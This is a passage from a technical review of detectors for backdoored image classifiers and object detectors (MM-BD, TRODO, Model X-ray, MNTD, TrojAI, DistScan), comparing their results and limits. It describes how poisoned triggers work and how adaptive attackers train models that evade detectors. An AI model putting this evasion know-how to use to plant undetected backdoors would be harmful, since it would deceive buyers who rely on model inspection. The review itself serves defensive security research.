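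Yang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier that uses weighted sums, strict orthogonality reduces every clean class's logit to zero and leaves the target class's logit positive. In a deep network, the penalty only discourages ordinary features, so they still have some effect.

To make detection hard, they poisoned roughly as few training pictures as would still give a high ASR. They trained ten models for each case and ran each detector five times on every model, since the random starting points affect the result. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, as the percentage of runs with the right verdict:

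| Models | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86 | 96 |
| Patch, all source classes | 82 | 92 |
| Warp, all source classes | 90 | 88 |
| Clean-label attack | 30 | 76 |
| Reduced colours, all source classes | 0 | 36 |
| Patch, one source class | 66 | 96 |
| Patch, one source class, trained not to affect others | 40 | 70 |
| Warp, one source class | 0 | 20 |

CSO helped in most cases, reducing both misses and false alarms. The low figures are partly due to the low poisoning rates. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pictures, plain MM-BD detected 78% of the clean-label backdoors and 66% of the reduced-colour ones, and CSO raised these figures to 100% and 88%. Published detection rates therefore depend heavily on the poisoning rate the experimenters chose, and an attacker has good reason to keep that rate as low as possible.

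A harder test used ten models that Yang and colleagues had trained to hide the differences between triggered and clean pictures in their internal features. MM-BD detected none of them. With CSO, it succeeded in 20 of 50 runs (40%), which does not necessarily mean it detected four of the ten models. Against a second attack that disguises internal features, the detection rate was 4% for MM-BD alone and 60% with CSO. Hiding works against CSO presumably because, if triggered pictures produce the same features as ordinary ones, a penalty on ordinary features also suppresses part of the trigger's effect.

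Yang and colleagues also tested CSO against attacks meant to undermine it. In one, the target class was "dog" and the trigger was made of pieces of a dog's face, so it shared features with that class. CSO still detected at least 90% of these backdoors, even when the face was plainly visible in the altered pictures. But this attacker only poisoned the data, while the one who defeated MM-BD controlled the training and worked directly against the margin statistic. An attacker with that control is a harder test, and a realistic one for a buyer who outsources training.

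### Pushing unfamiliar pictures into a class

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents TRODO, a detector that also measures how easily the defender can make a model confident. TRODO starts from out-of-distribution pictures, which are unlike the kind of data the model learned from. For example, a picture of a fish is out of distribution for CIFAR-10, which has no fish class.

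A well-behaved classifier should have low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. With ten classes, its highest class probability should be near 1/10. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that poisoning creates "blind spots", regions where the model treats unfamiliar inputs as familiar. As a first check, they added known triggers to out-of-distribution inputs such as random noise. For every trigger tested, backdoored models became much more confident about these inputs than clean models did.

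Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, the program looks for a small change that raises the model's confidence in any class. If P(x) is the highest class probability for picture x, and x* is the picture after the change, the model's score is the average of

P(x*) − P(x)

over the out-of-distribution pictures. Suppose the average probability starts at 0.10. If the changes raise it to 0.50 in a clean model and 0.80 in a suspect one, their scores are 0.40 and 0.70. A higher score is more suspicious.

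Starting pictures that resemble the training data lie closer to the decision boundary, so small changes affect them more and the gap between clean and backdoored models is wider. If the defender has some clean pictures, the program creates starting pictures by distorting these until their class is unrecognisable. If she has none, it distorts pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs.

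The size of the permitted change matters too, because a large enough change would make any model confident. The program sets the limit using a surrogate, a separate classifier that the defender knows to be clean. It finds the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average highest probability to 0.5, and allows a change of the same size for the suspect. The surrogate's scores also provide the baseline for the alarm threshold.

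TRODO reached 90.7% accuracy with a small set of clean images and 79.4% without any, in tests covering eight attacks and TrojAI models. Because its score doesn't compare classes, TRODO can also work when every class is a target, where MM-BD's outlier test fails.

Mirzaei and colleagues pay particular attention to attackers who combine poisoning with adversarial training, which weakened earlier detectors. They report that TRODO remains effective because such training protects a network against small changes to familiar pictures but leaves it vulnerable to changes to unfamiliar ones. However, adversarial training isn't aimed at TRODO's score. An attacker who knew the score would instead try to control the model's confidence on unfamiliar pictures, and these results don't show how well TRODO would work against that attack.

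MM-BD avoids the problem of differences between clean models by comparing classes within one model. Using a surrogate brings the problem back, because the defender can learn from one surrogate how much the score varies between pictures, but not how much it varies between clean models.

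## Model X-ray: mapping decision regions from predicted labels alone

*Model X-ray*, by Su and colleagues, needs only a model's predicted labels, whereas MM-BD and TRODO need its weights. The defender uses three clean images to define a plane through the input space, queries the model at thousands of points on that plane, and measures how much of it each class occupies.

### Drawing a map

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) developed these maps in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* to see whether separate training runs produce similar decision boundaries. Su and colleagues adapted them to look for backdoors.

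A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Three pictures x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub> fix a plane in that space, and every point on the plane is a mixture

x = a·x<sub>1</sub> + b·x<sub>2</sub> + c·x<sub>3</sub>, with a + b + c = 1.

If no weight is negative, the point lies inside the triangle formed by the three pictures and looks like a blend of them. Farther out, some weights are negative and others exceed 1, and the mixture soon stops resembling a photograph.

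The program draws the plane so that distances on the map equal distances between the pictures. It first computes the differences v<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>. The first axis of the map runs along v<sub>1</sub>, and the second runs along the part of v<sub>2</sub> perpendicular to v<sub>1</sub>. For example, if both differences have length 10 and the part of v<sub>2</sub> along v<sub>1</sub> has length 6, the three pictures are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (6, 8).

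Next, the program extends the map beyond the three pictures by a factor of 5 in every direction and lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over it. It turns each grid point back into a picture, queries the model and colours the point by the predicted class. Somepalli and colleagues used a factor of 1, but Su and colleagues found that a narrow map may not show the effects of a backdoor. Su and colleagues draw 20 maps per model, each from three random clean pictures, for a total of 60 pictures and 200,000 queries.

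Nearly all of these queries lie far from any real picture. If extending by a factor of 5 means adding five widths on each side, the map is 11 times as wide and 11 times as high as the rectangle around the three pictures, so that rectangle holds only about 83 of the map's 10,000 points. Many of the other points have pixel values darker than black or brighter than white. A buyer who has downloaded the model can enter such values, but a remote service that accepts ordinary picture files would clip or reject them. The method may therefore suit downloaded models better than the remote services for which Su and colleagues proposed it in the first version of their paper.

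The maps still have to pass through real pictures, and a lemma in the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* suggests why. Take a network whose output f lies between 0 and 1, for pictures with n pixel values, and suppose the output never changes by more than L/√n times the distance between two pictures. For a picture of uniform random noise, the output lies within t of its median with a probability of at least

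1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

With n = 3,072, L = 10 and t = 0.1, this is about 92%. An L of 10 is a loose limit, since it lets the output go from 0 to 1 when every pixel changes by a tenth of its range. Even so, the network gives nearly the same output for almost all noise pictures, and a map drawn through three of them would probably show little.

### Two signs and two scores

Su and colleagues observed that on maps of backdoored models, the regions around the three clean pictures shrink and the target class surrounds them. The target class sometimes covered 80% to 90% of the area, averaged over 20 maps. If a backdoor has a single target, the defender can therefore identify the target as the class with the largest area.

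Su and colleagues attribute both signs to the backdoor's shortcut, which lets a picture reach the target class after a smaller move across the plane. They also cite earlier measurements with random noise, in which triggered pictures lay farther from the decision boundary than clean ones. That would fit with the target class having a large region of its own.

Each sign has its own score, and in both cases a low value is suspicious. The first is the Rényi entropy of the areas, which measures how evenly the classes share the map. If p<sub>m</sub> is the share of the map that class m occupies, the entropy of order α is

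H<sub>α</sub> = 1/(1 − α) · ln(Σ<sub>m</sub> p<sub>m</sub><sup>α</sup>),

and Su and colleagues set α to 10. Suppose one class holds 0.85 of the map and three others hold 0.05 each. Then 0.85<sup>10</sup> is 0.197, the other terms are negligible, and the entropy is −ln(0.197)/9, or 0.18. If four classes hold 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the sum is about 0.0000079 and the entropy is 1.31. The paper's threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.873, so the first map looks backdoored and the second looks clean.

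At order 10, the largest share, p<sub>max</sub>, dominates the sum, so the entropy is close to −(10/9) · ln(p<sub>max</sub>). With natural logarithms, the threshold of 0.873 corresponds to one class holding about 46% of the map. The entropy score therefore measures little more than the size of the largest region, which may be why Su and colleagues found that changing α made almost no difference.

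The second score, the area score, is the share of the map covered by the classes of the three clean pictures. Suppose the pictures show a frog, a ship and a dog, whose classes cover 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 of the map, and the target class, "airplane", covers the other 0.83. The area score is then 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.17, just under the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.184.

The area score could be very misleading if one of the three pictures belonged to the target class. With an airplane in place of the frog, the sum would be 0.83 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.92, and the model would look unusually clean. The defender doesn't know the target class, so they can't avoid such triples. Su and colleagues therefore count a region only if it covers less than half the map, which lowers the score to 0.09.

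To reach a verdict, the defender averages each score over the 20 maps and compares the average with that score's threshold. The results got only slightly worse when Su and colleagues used as few as 5 maps, or a grid of 60 by 60 points. Adding noise or adversarial changes to the starting pictures broke up the regions a little but hardly affected detection, so the 60 pictures don't have to be perfectly clean.

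### Setting the thresholds

Su and colleagues set the thresholds using a small set of known clean and backdoored models. They chose the value with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of backdoored models flagged) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They then tested the thresholds on backdoored models downloaded from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark.

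| Dataset | Classes | Entropy threshold | Area threshold | Accuracy on downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.873 | 0.184 | 87.5% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 43 | 2.040 | 0.134 | 93.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.194 | 0.040 | 100% |

A model with an entropy of 1.5 would count as backdoored on the road-sign dataset and as clean on the other two. The buyer can't work out the entropy threshold from the number of classes, because it rises from 10 classes to 43 and then falls at 100. The layout of the decision regions depends on how the classes are arranged in the space of images, which differs from task to task.

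Thresholds carry over better within one dataset. Somepalli and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same architecture gave very similar maps, while different architectures gave visibly different ones. Su and colleagues compared four architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that backdoored models consistently scored lower than clean ones. A buyer whose task resembles a public benchmark could perhaps use that benchmark's threshold. For a new task, someone has to train clean and backdoored models first to set a threshold, so the method needs more than its 60 pictures.

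The accuracies in the table give little idea of how often the thresholds would flag a clean model, because Su and colleagues describe only backdoored models in this test. In the first version of the paper, they reported that clean models trained on CIFAR-10 had an average entropy of 1.081, safely above the threshold, but an average area score of 0.180, slightly below the 0.184 threshold they later adopted. If those averages are typical, the area score would flag an ordinary clean model.

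Su and colleagues also trained clean models on versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far more pictures than others. Depending on the imbalance, the area score ranged from 0.165 to 0.203 and the entropy from 0.987 to 1.074. They conclude that imbalance has no real effect. That seems right for the entropy, but the area scores fall on both sides of the threshold, so imbalance in the training data could change the verdict on a clean model.

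### Comparison with other detectors

Su and colleagues trained 640 models for their main experiment. For each of four pairs of dataset and architecture, they trained 20 clean models and, for each of seven attacks, 20 backdoored models. Three pairs used convolutional networks. The fourth used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches, on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The triggers included visible patches, faint patterns and changes that differ from picture to picture. All seven attacks sent every triggered picture to one target class, and the attacks that relied on poisoning altered 10% of the training pictures.

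They compared the two scores with Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and MNTD, a detector that learns from a pool of clean and backdoored models. The average AUROCs over the seven attacks were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-10 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.768 | 0.890 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| MNTD | 0.603 | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| MM-BD | 0.863 | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.207 |
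| Model X-ray, entropy | 0.890 | 0.985 | 0.911 | 0.879 |
| Model X-ray, area | 0.892 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.944 |

Both scores beat the other detectors in every column, although they used the least information about the model. The lead is narrow on CIFAR-10, where MM-BD did better than either score on three of the seven attacks. The two Model X-ray scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 on these three. One of the attacks adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern, another reduces the number of colours, and the third, TrojanNN, uses a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. In the supplement, Su and colleagues report that the target class in these models dominates only farther from the clean pictures, and that extending the maps to cover greater distances improved the entropy score.

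MM-BD's AUROC of 0.207 on the transformers is much worse than guessing. The margins did carry information, because reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.793, but a buyer without models of known status would have no reason to reverse it. Su and colleagues link the failure to the larger architecture, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the ImageNet-10 images were also larger than the others and there were fewer than 9,500 of them for training.

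One of the seven attacks, LIRA, makes detection easier in this test than it would be for a buyer. Its models classified only 64.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.5% for clean models, and 12.9% of the road signs, compared with 90.4%. Nobody would accept such a model, and one that gets most inputs wrong may well have an unusual map for that reason alone. Without LIRA, the area score's CIFAR-10 average falls from 0.892 to 0.874 and MM-BD's falls from 0.863 to 0.849, so the area score's average is still higher.

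The maps are also quick to compute. Model X-ray took 36.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model on one graphics processor, compared with 75.2 seconds for MM-BD and 243.4 for Neural Cleanse. The gap widens with more classes, because MM-BD and Neural Cleanse run a separate search for each class. On CIFAR-100, Model X-ray still took 36 seconds, while MM-BD took almost 14 minutes and Neural Cleanse about 40. MNTD needed only a fraction of a second per model, but Su and colleagues first had to train 2,048 other models for each dataset, and training the detector took another 12 hours on CIFAR-10.

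### Several targets and little poison

Neither score compares classes with one another, so Model X-ray doesn't have to assume that most classes are clean. Su and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers, varying how many source classes the backdoor acts on and how many target classes it has. They trained ten models for each case. "Three to three" means three source classes each have their own target.

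| Sources and targets | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | Entropy | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten to one | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Five to one | 0.845 | 0.571 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Two to one | 0.784 | 0.006 | 0.824 | 0.967 |
| One to one | 0.826 | 0.081 | 0.829 | 0.862 |
| Three to three | 0.423 | 0.007 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| Five to five | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
| Ten to ten | 0.439 | 0.671 | 0.423 | 0.746 |

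The entropy score fails when every class is a target, because the ten target classes split the surrounding area and none dominates. The regions around the clean pictures still shrink, so the area score is still somewhat useful.

The AUROC of 0.006 in the MM-BD column means that the method almost always ranked backdoored models as less suspicious than clean ones. This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Yang and colleagues, where plain MM-BD gave the right verdict in 66% of runs on patch backdoors with one source class. They used different training settings and poisoning rates, so one of the two experiments may have tested MM-BD under unusual conditions. A buyer should be wary of taking either result as its normal performance.

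Su and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% on CIFAR-10 and found that detection improved as the rate rose. They note that some attacks also work less well at 1%. The main comparison used 10%, so its AUROCs for the poisoning attacks are probably higher than a buyer could expect against an attacker who poisons as few images as possible.

### Blended and WaNet

Su and colleagues leave two well-known attacks out of the main comparison and discuss them separately. One of these, Blended, mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. In the published paper, they report that it can get past the entropy score, while in the first version they wrote that it could bypass their detection altogether. They suggest that a large network has enough spare capacity to learn the blended pattern without forming a shortcut, but they don't test this. If they are right, a backdoor can work well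 without leaving the mark that the maps are supposed to reveal.

WaNet, which warps each picture slightly, makes the clean pictures' regions larger than in a clean model, the opposite of the expected effect. Su and colleagues think the warped training pictures act as data augmentation, which means training on slightly altered copies so that a network copes better with small changes. Edraki and colleagues had offered much the same explanation for the many-to-many backdoors that moved the boundary further away.

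Su and colleagues describe WaNet as a case that the area score can distinguish, and WaNet models do score differently from clean ones. But their decision rule flags a model only if its score is at or below the threshold, so a WaNet model would pass. The defender could add an upper threshold to flag unusually large regions too, but would then need to know how large a clean model's regions can get. The upper threshold might also flag a model from an honest supplier who used more augmentation than usual.

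### What a plane can miss

The corner-pixel example is a difficult case for this method. Suppose the three clean pictures all have a dark corner. The corner pixel is then 0 in each of them, and in any mixture it is

a · 0 + b · 0 + c · 0 = 0.

No point on the plane has a bright corner, however far the map extends, so the clean and backdoored classifiers return the same label at every grid point. Their maps and scores are therefore identical. More maps or a finer grid would not reveal the difference between the classifiers, but brightening the pixels one at a time would.

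In real networks, unlike the toy, poisoning changes weights that the network also uses for ordinary pictures, and Model X-ray relies on these side effects. The corners of CIFAR-10 photographs also vary in brightness, so points far out on the plane have extremely bright or dark corners, which might partly imitate a patch trigger. Su and colleagues did not test MNIST, which would have been interesting because its corners are always dark. They did not test semantic backdoors either, and a mixture of three pictures that lack the trigger property is unlikely to have it.

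The grid can also miss narrow regions. On a map 11 times as wide as the rectangle around the three pictures, neighbouring points are about a ninth of that rectangle's width apart, and a narrower region can fall between them. A defender with the weights could avoid this by using the method in *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which computes exactly where the decision boundary runs. It applies to networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer's units divide the slice into polygons along straight lines. Within each polygon, the layer acts as a weighted sum, so the second layer's units cut it along straight lines again, and so on to the last layer. The decision boundary within each of the final polygons is also a straight line.

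The exact method takes time. Humayun and colleagues needed about seven minutes to find 1,000 polygons in a network with 138 million weights, while Model X-ray labels all the grid points of 20 maps in under two minutes, even on the vision transformer. The exact method also doesn't apply to standard vision transformers, because parts of them are not piecewise linear. It would not help with the corner pixel either, because the relevant boundary lies outside the slice.

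### If the attacker knows about the maps

Neither the paper nor its supplement tests an adaptive attacker, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. Blended and WaNet predate Model X-ray and were not designed to evade it, yet each evades one of its scores. An attacker who expects the maps would therefore have an advantage that the seven attacks in the main comparison lacked.

An attacker might be able to hide from the maps without losing much accuracy. The attacker who defeated MM-BD lost about three percentage points on clean pictures, but the map scores depend almost entirely on labels for distant mixtures that no customer would submit. A model can change those labels without getting any more ordinary pictures wrong. But the defender chooses her triples at random, so the attacker would have to change the model's behaviour without knowing which planes she will draw. Separate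 training runs give similar maps, so a change that works on some planes may well carry over to others, but only an experiment could show how far it carries over and how much it lowers the ASR.

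## Detectors trained on pools of clean and backdoored models

Su and colleagues chose in advance what Model X-ray would measure, and needed models of known status only to set its thresholds. A defender can instead train a classifier to learn how backdoored models differ from clean ones. She trains many models of both kinds, records how each responds to a few inputs, and trains the classifier on those responses. She then applies it to the suspect model's responses.

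### MNTD

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the best-known detector of this kind, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). The defender uses clean data amounting to 2% of the standard training set to train 2,048 clean models, which differ only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones.

For each backdoored model, the program draws a random trigger, a random target class and a share of training pictures to poison, between 5% and 50%. It applies the trigger much as Neural Cleanse does, with a mask m and a pattern t, but the mask holds only zeros and ones, and the trigger also has a transparency α:

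x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x).

A small mask with α = 0 gives an opaque sticker, and a mask over the whole picture with α = 0.9 gives a faint pattern.

The models in the pool are fairly inaccurate because the defender has so little data. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models Xu and colleagues used as suspects. This low accuracy doesn't matter as long as a backdoor affects an inaccurate model in much the same way as an accurate one.

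Next, the defender needs inputs to which clean and backdoored models respond differently, and MNTD uses ten of them. A model with ten classes returns 100 scores for these inputs, which a small two-layer network combines into a single suspicion score. The inputs start as random noise, and the defender optimizes them together with the network by gradient descent. The weights of the models in her pool let her calculate how changing a pixel would affect the detector's errors. To test a suspect model, she needs only its class scores for the ten finished inputs.

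Xu and colleagues trained detectors on clean and backdoored models for digits, photographs, speech commands, electricity records and film reviews. The AUROC was above 0.9 in eight of nine experiments and averaged 0.97. They also tried training the detector on clean models alone, so that it would flag anything unusual. This worked very well on the electricity records but reached at most 0.62 on the digits, and they don't know why. Having many clean models is evidently not always enough to detect backdoors, at least when a program has to learn which differences matter.

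### Universal Litmus Patterns

A few months earlier, *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) had proposed nearly the same design. It also optimises a few input images together with a classifier, but the classifier is simpler, a weighted sum of the logits. The method discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly switches off parts of the pool's models during training, to make the patterns depend less on the details of particular networks.

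The pool used ten of 20 hand-drawn triggers, and the test used the other ten. Each backdoor made the model classify triggered images from one source class as one target class. With ten patterns, the detector's AUROC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet, and 0.90 or 0.96 on road signs, depending on the architecture.

To see how much the optimisation contributed, Kolouri and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' responses to random noise. These classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.68 on the other datasets, but on MNIST a single noise image was enough to reach 0.94. A high score on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a detector works well.

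They suspect that each optimised pattern works because it combines many possible triggers. The corner-pixel example shows how that could happen. Suppose each backdoored classifier in the pool has a trigger in one corner of the picture, and the pool covers all four corners. A black picture with four white corners then shifts the margin by 6 in every backdoored classifier and doesn't change it in any clean one, so one query would separate the two groups.

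### The cost of a pool

Checking a model takes milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes into building the detector. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train each small MNIST model, or about 14 hours for all 4,096. In their 2024 comparison, Su and colleagues used half as many models, 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored, and reported a training time of 12.3 hours for CIFAR-10 and 20.5 hours for ImageNet-10.

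MM-BD took 75 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, so MNTD saves time overall only after about 590 suspect models. These must all be models for the same task, because a detector trained on a CIFAR-10 pool can't check road-sign classifiers. A marketplace that receives many similar models might find MNTD worthwhile, but a buyer with one model to check would not.

A smaller pool takes less compute to train. Xu and colleagues got good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, though accuracy kept rising as they added more. Berta and colleagues use only 14 of each, but to calibrate a distance rather than to train a classifier.

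### What the pool leaves out

In the example with four white corners, the detector would miss a backdoor triggered by a pixel in the middle of the picture, because the query leaves that pixel black. The detector learns whatever separates the clean models in its pool from the backdoored ones, and that depends on which backdoors its makers included.

Kolouri and colleagues found that detection got worse when they changed only the size of the trigger. On road signs, patterns optimised on 7 × 7 triggers reached an AUROC of 0.83 against 5 × 5 triggers, and those optimised on 5 × 5 triggers reached 0.80 against 7 × 7 triggers. When the sizes matched, the same number of patterns reached 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture.

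Xu and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained their detector on a pool in which every backdoor had a single target class and was planted by poisoning the data. They then tested it on larger trigger shapes, on backdoors that move every class to the next one, and on two attacks that alter a finished model. The AUROC was at least 0.89 in all these tests. It was lower, between 0.81 and 0.90, for suspects with an architecture missing from the pool, but that test used the task of telling dogs from cats, for which the pool was also much smaller.

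In the comparison by Su and colleagues, however, MNTD was little better than guessing. They blame the difficulty of carrying over what it learned in the pool to other attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because MNTD also failed on ordinary patches, which make up most of its standard pool. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, the two papers reverse the order of two detectors:

| AUROC, patch triggers, CIFAR-10 | MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
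|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The suspect models of Xu and colleagues were small networks that misclassified about four in ten pictures, while the clean models of Su and colleagues were over 92% accurate. MNTD may transfer badly to large, accurate networks, which are the ones people buy, but neither paper tests this directly.

Xu and colleagues propose adding new kinds of backdoor to the pool as they appear. This helps once someone has described an attack, but it does less for the first buyer who encounters it. A semantic backdoor doesn't fit their formula because it has no mask or pattern.

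### TrojAI

A team that builds both the pool and the test models can easily make the test too similar to the pool. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, an independent team built the test models. According to IARPA, the programme ran in rounds, each with datasets made for particular applications. Research teams developed detectors and saw their results on a public leaderboard. After each round, the evaluators studied where the detectors had worked.

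NIST, the US standards institute, ran the submitted programs on its own server. The leaderboard scored each program by the cross-entropy loss of its estimated probability that a model was backdoored. A detector that always outputs 50% gets a loss of 0.69. Unlike AUROC, this measure penalises a detector that ranks models well but assigns a high probability to the wrong label for some of them.

The models varied widely in their triggers. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes polygon triggers of different shapes, colours, sizes and positions, and Instagram-style photo filters. IARPA (2024) also mentions naturally occurring triggers that appear only when the attacker wants them to.

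The number of classes also varied, which is a problem for MNTD because its classifier takes a fixed number of scores. For each class, Sikka and colleagues' program instead finds the neurons near the output that push clean pictures of other classes towards that class. It then strengthens those neurons step by step and records how quickly the model's accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the neurons encode a trigger. The network that takes these accuracy curves as input can handle any number of classes in any order. On more than 1,000 models, they report a gain of about 10% over earlier methods, but their program needs the suspect model's weights.

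NIST also set minimum standards for its test models, including accuracy and ASR. The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a separate collection of leftover models, some of which missed those two requirements. The standards stopped teams from losing points over backdoors that hardly worked. But they also mean the results provide little evidence about detecting weak backdoors, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues had found hardest to detect with MM-BD. A backdoor that works one time in three could still be useful to some attackers.

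Trigger inversion and weight analysis won the rounds, but doing well in one round did not guarantee doing well in the next, as Edraki and colleagues found with their own detector. NIST warns that a leaderboard score applies only to its dataset and does not measure a detector's general quality.

The programme published its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* in early 2026. The report credits the programme with mapping the threat and pioneering the basic detection methods, and says the field still has unsolved problems. The programme's datasets are public, so a new detector can be tested on models its developers did not build.

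### Object detection

The detectors described so far inspect models that give a whole image one label. An object-detection model instead draws a box around each object and labels each box. It first proposes many overlapping candidate boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) presented DistScan, which examines the candidate detections a model produces before the clean-up step (non-maximum suppression, or NMS). It compares the share of each object class among the suspect model's candidates with the share in its training data, and does not need a pool of models to learn from. If 40% of the labelled objects in the training pictures are people, about 40% of a clean model's candidates should be people. Poisoning shifts the shares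 among the candidates, even on pictures without the trigger.

The defender runs clean pictures through the model, drops candidates with a confidence below 0.0005, and counts the rest by class. She then compares the resulting shares, B, with the shares in the training data, R, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(B, R) = ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> B<sub>c</sub> ln(B<sub>c</sub>/M<sub>c</sub>) + ½ Σ<sub>c</sub> R<sub>c</sub> ln(R<sub>c</sub>/M<sub>c</sub>), with M = (B + R)/2.

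The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. If the training data are 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs, a model whose candidates split 48/31/21 has a divergence of about 0.0002, and one whose candidates split 30/30/40 has a divergence of about 0.03. The program flags a model if its divergence exceeds a threshold.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models, covering two datasets and two architectures, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Each combination had 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models for each of three attacks, which make the detector mislabel objects, miss them, or report many that aren't there. DistScan's average accuracy was 97.0%. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method for object detection, flagged no models and so scored 50%. MIA applies only to Faster R-CNN, where it averaged 68.5% and DistScan averaged 95.8%. The paper's headline lead of 27.32 percentage points matches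 this gap, so it covers only Faster R-CNN.

Each method's threshold was the one that gave the best accuracy on the test models, which inflates the accuracy of all three. DistScan's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was still at least 0.91 in every setting. On another 360 models with other attacks and architectures, it averaged 0.87.

Accuracy is sensitive to the other settings. Raising the confidence limit from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy on Faster R-CNN from 95% to 68% on one of the datasets. Using whole pictures instead of crops of single objects cut it from 96% to 68% on the other. A buyer with a new architecture would have to find suitable settings herself, and would probably still need clean and backdoored models to do so. She also needs the true class proportions of the training data, and if she gets them from the supplier, she has to trust the supplier whose model she is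 testing.

### How researchers usually test detectors

Abad and colleagues surveyed backdoor defences and found that over 73% had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet-1K. Most tests use visible patches and wrong labels. Researchers seldom test clean-label attacks or faint triggers, and almost never report running time or memory use. They also report too little about how their defences behave on clean models, which a buyer needs to know because most of the models she inspects are presumably clean.

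Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that results on easy datasets often did not hold on harder ones. This is not surprising, given how well random noise did on MNIST.

MNTD's tests were better than most by these standards. Xu and colleagues reported the preparation time and included speech, tabular data and text. They also tested MNTD against an attacker who knew how it worked, which Abad and colleagues say hardly anyone does.

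### When the attacker knows the detector

Both early papers found that an attacker with full access to the detector can train a backdoored model that evades it. The models trained to evade MNTD lost almost no accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) let the attacker and detector retrain in turn, and prove that under their assumptions the attacker ends up undetected.

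How much this matters to a buyer depends mainly on how much of the detector the attacker can see. In the introduction of *Game of Trojans*, the attacker has the detector's parameters, but in its threat model the attacker can only train a substitute. Xu and colleagues had already shown that the difference is large. In a second version of MNTD, the defender gives the classifier secret random weights and optimises only the queries. She can draw new weights for each inspection and reuse the same pool of models. This version still achieved AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.97 against attackers who had trained against their own copy of it, whereas attackers with full access to the original MNTD always evaded it.

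The second version, which relies on secrecy, did worse on some ordinary backdoors. For faint patterns on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.84. The secrecy may also be hard to keep, because if a marketplace scans every upload, an attacker can learn a little about the detector from each verdict.

The proof also assumes that the retraining reaches its ideal end point, where clean and backdoored models respond identically to the detector's queries. A detector would then have an AUROC of 0.5. In the experiments of Sahabandu and colleagues, MNTD's AUROC was between 0 and 0.04 when the attacker moved last. The backdoored models evaded MNTD, but they were still clearly different from the clean ones. At an AUROC of 0, a defender who also flagged models that looked too clean would have caught them all. Kolouri and colleagues had similarly found that models trained to fool their patterns formed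 a third group, distinct from both the clean and the ordinary backdoored ones.

The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.88 when the defender retrained last. A buyer inspects the model after the attacker has finished with it, but to retrain her detector this way, she would need examples of models trained to evade it.

The proof covers only responses to random inputs of the kind MNTD starts from. A backdoored model still has to behave differently when the trigger is present, so other queries might expose it. Sahabandu and colleagues also tested three other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, whose AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.67. But those tests used a different backdoor, which makes the model assign inputs from each class to the next class. Neural Cleanse was not designed to find this kind of backdoor, so the drop may have little to do with the retraining.

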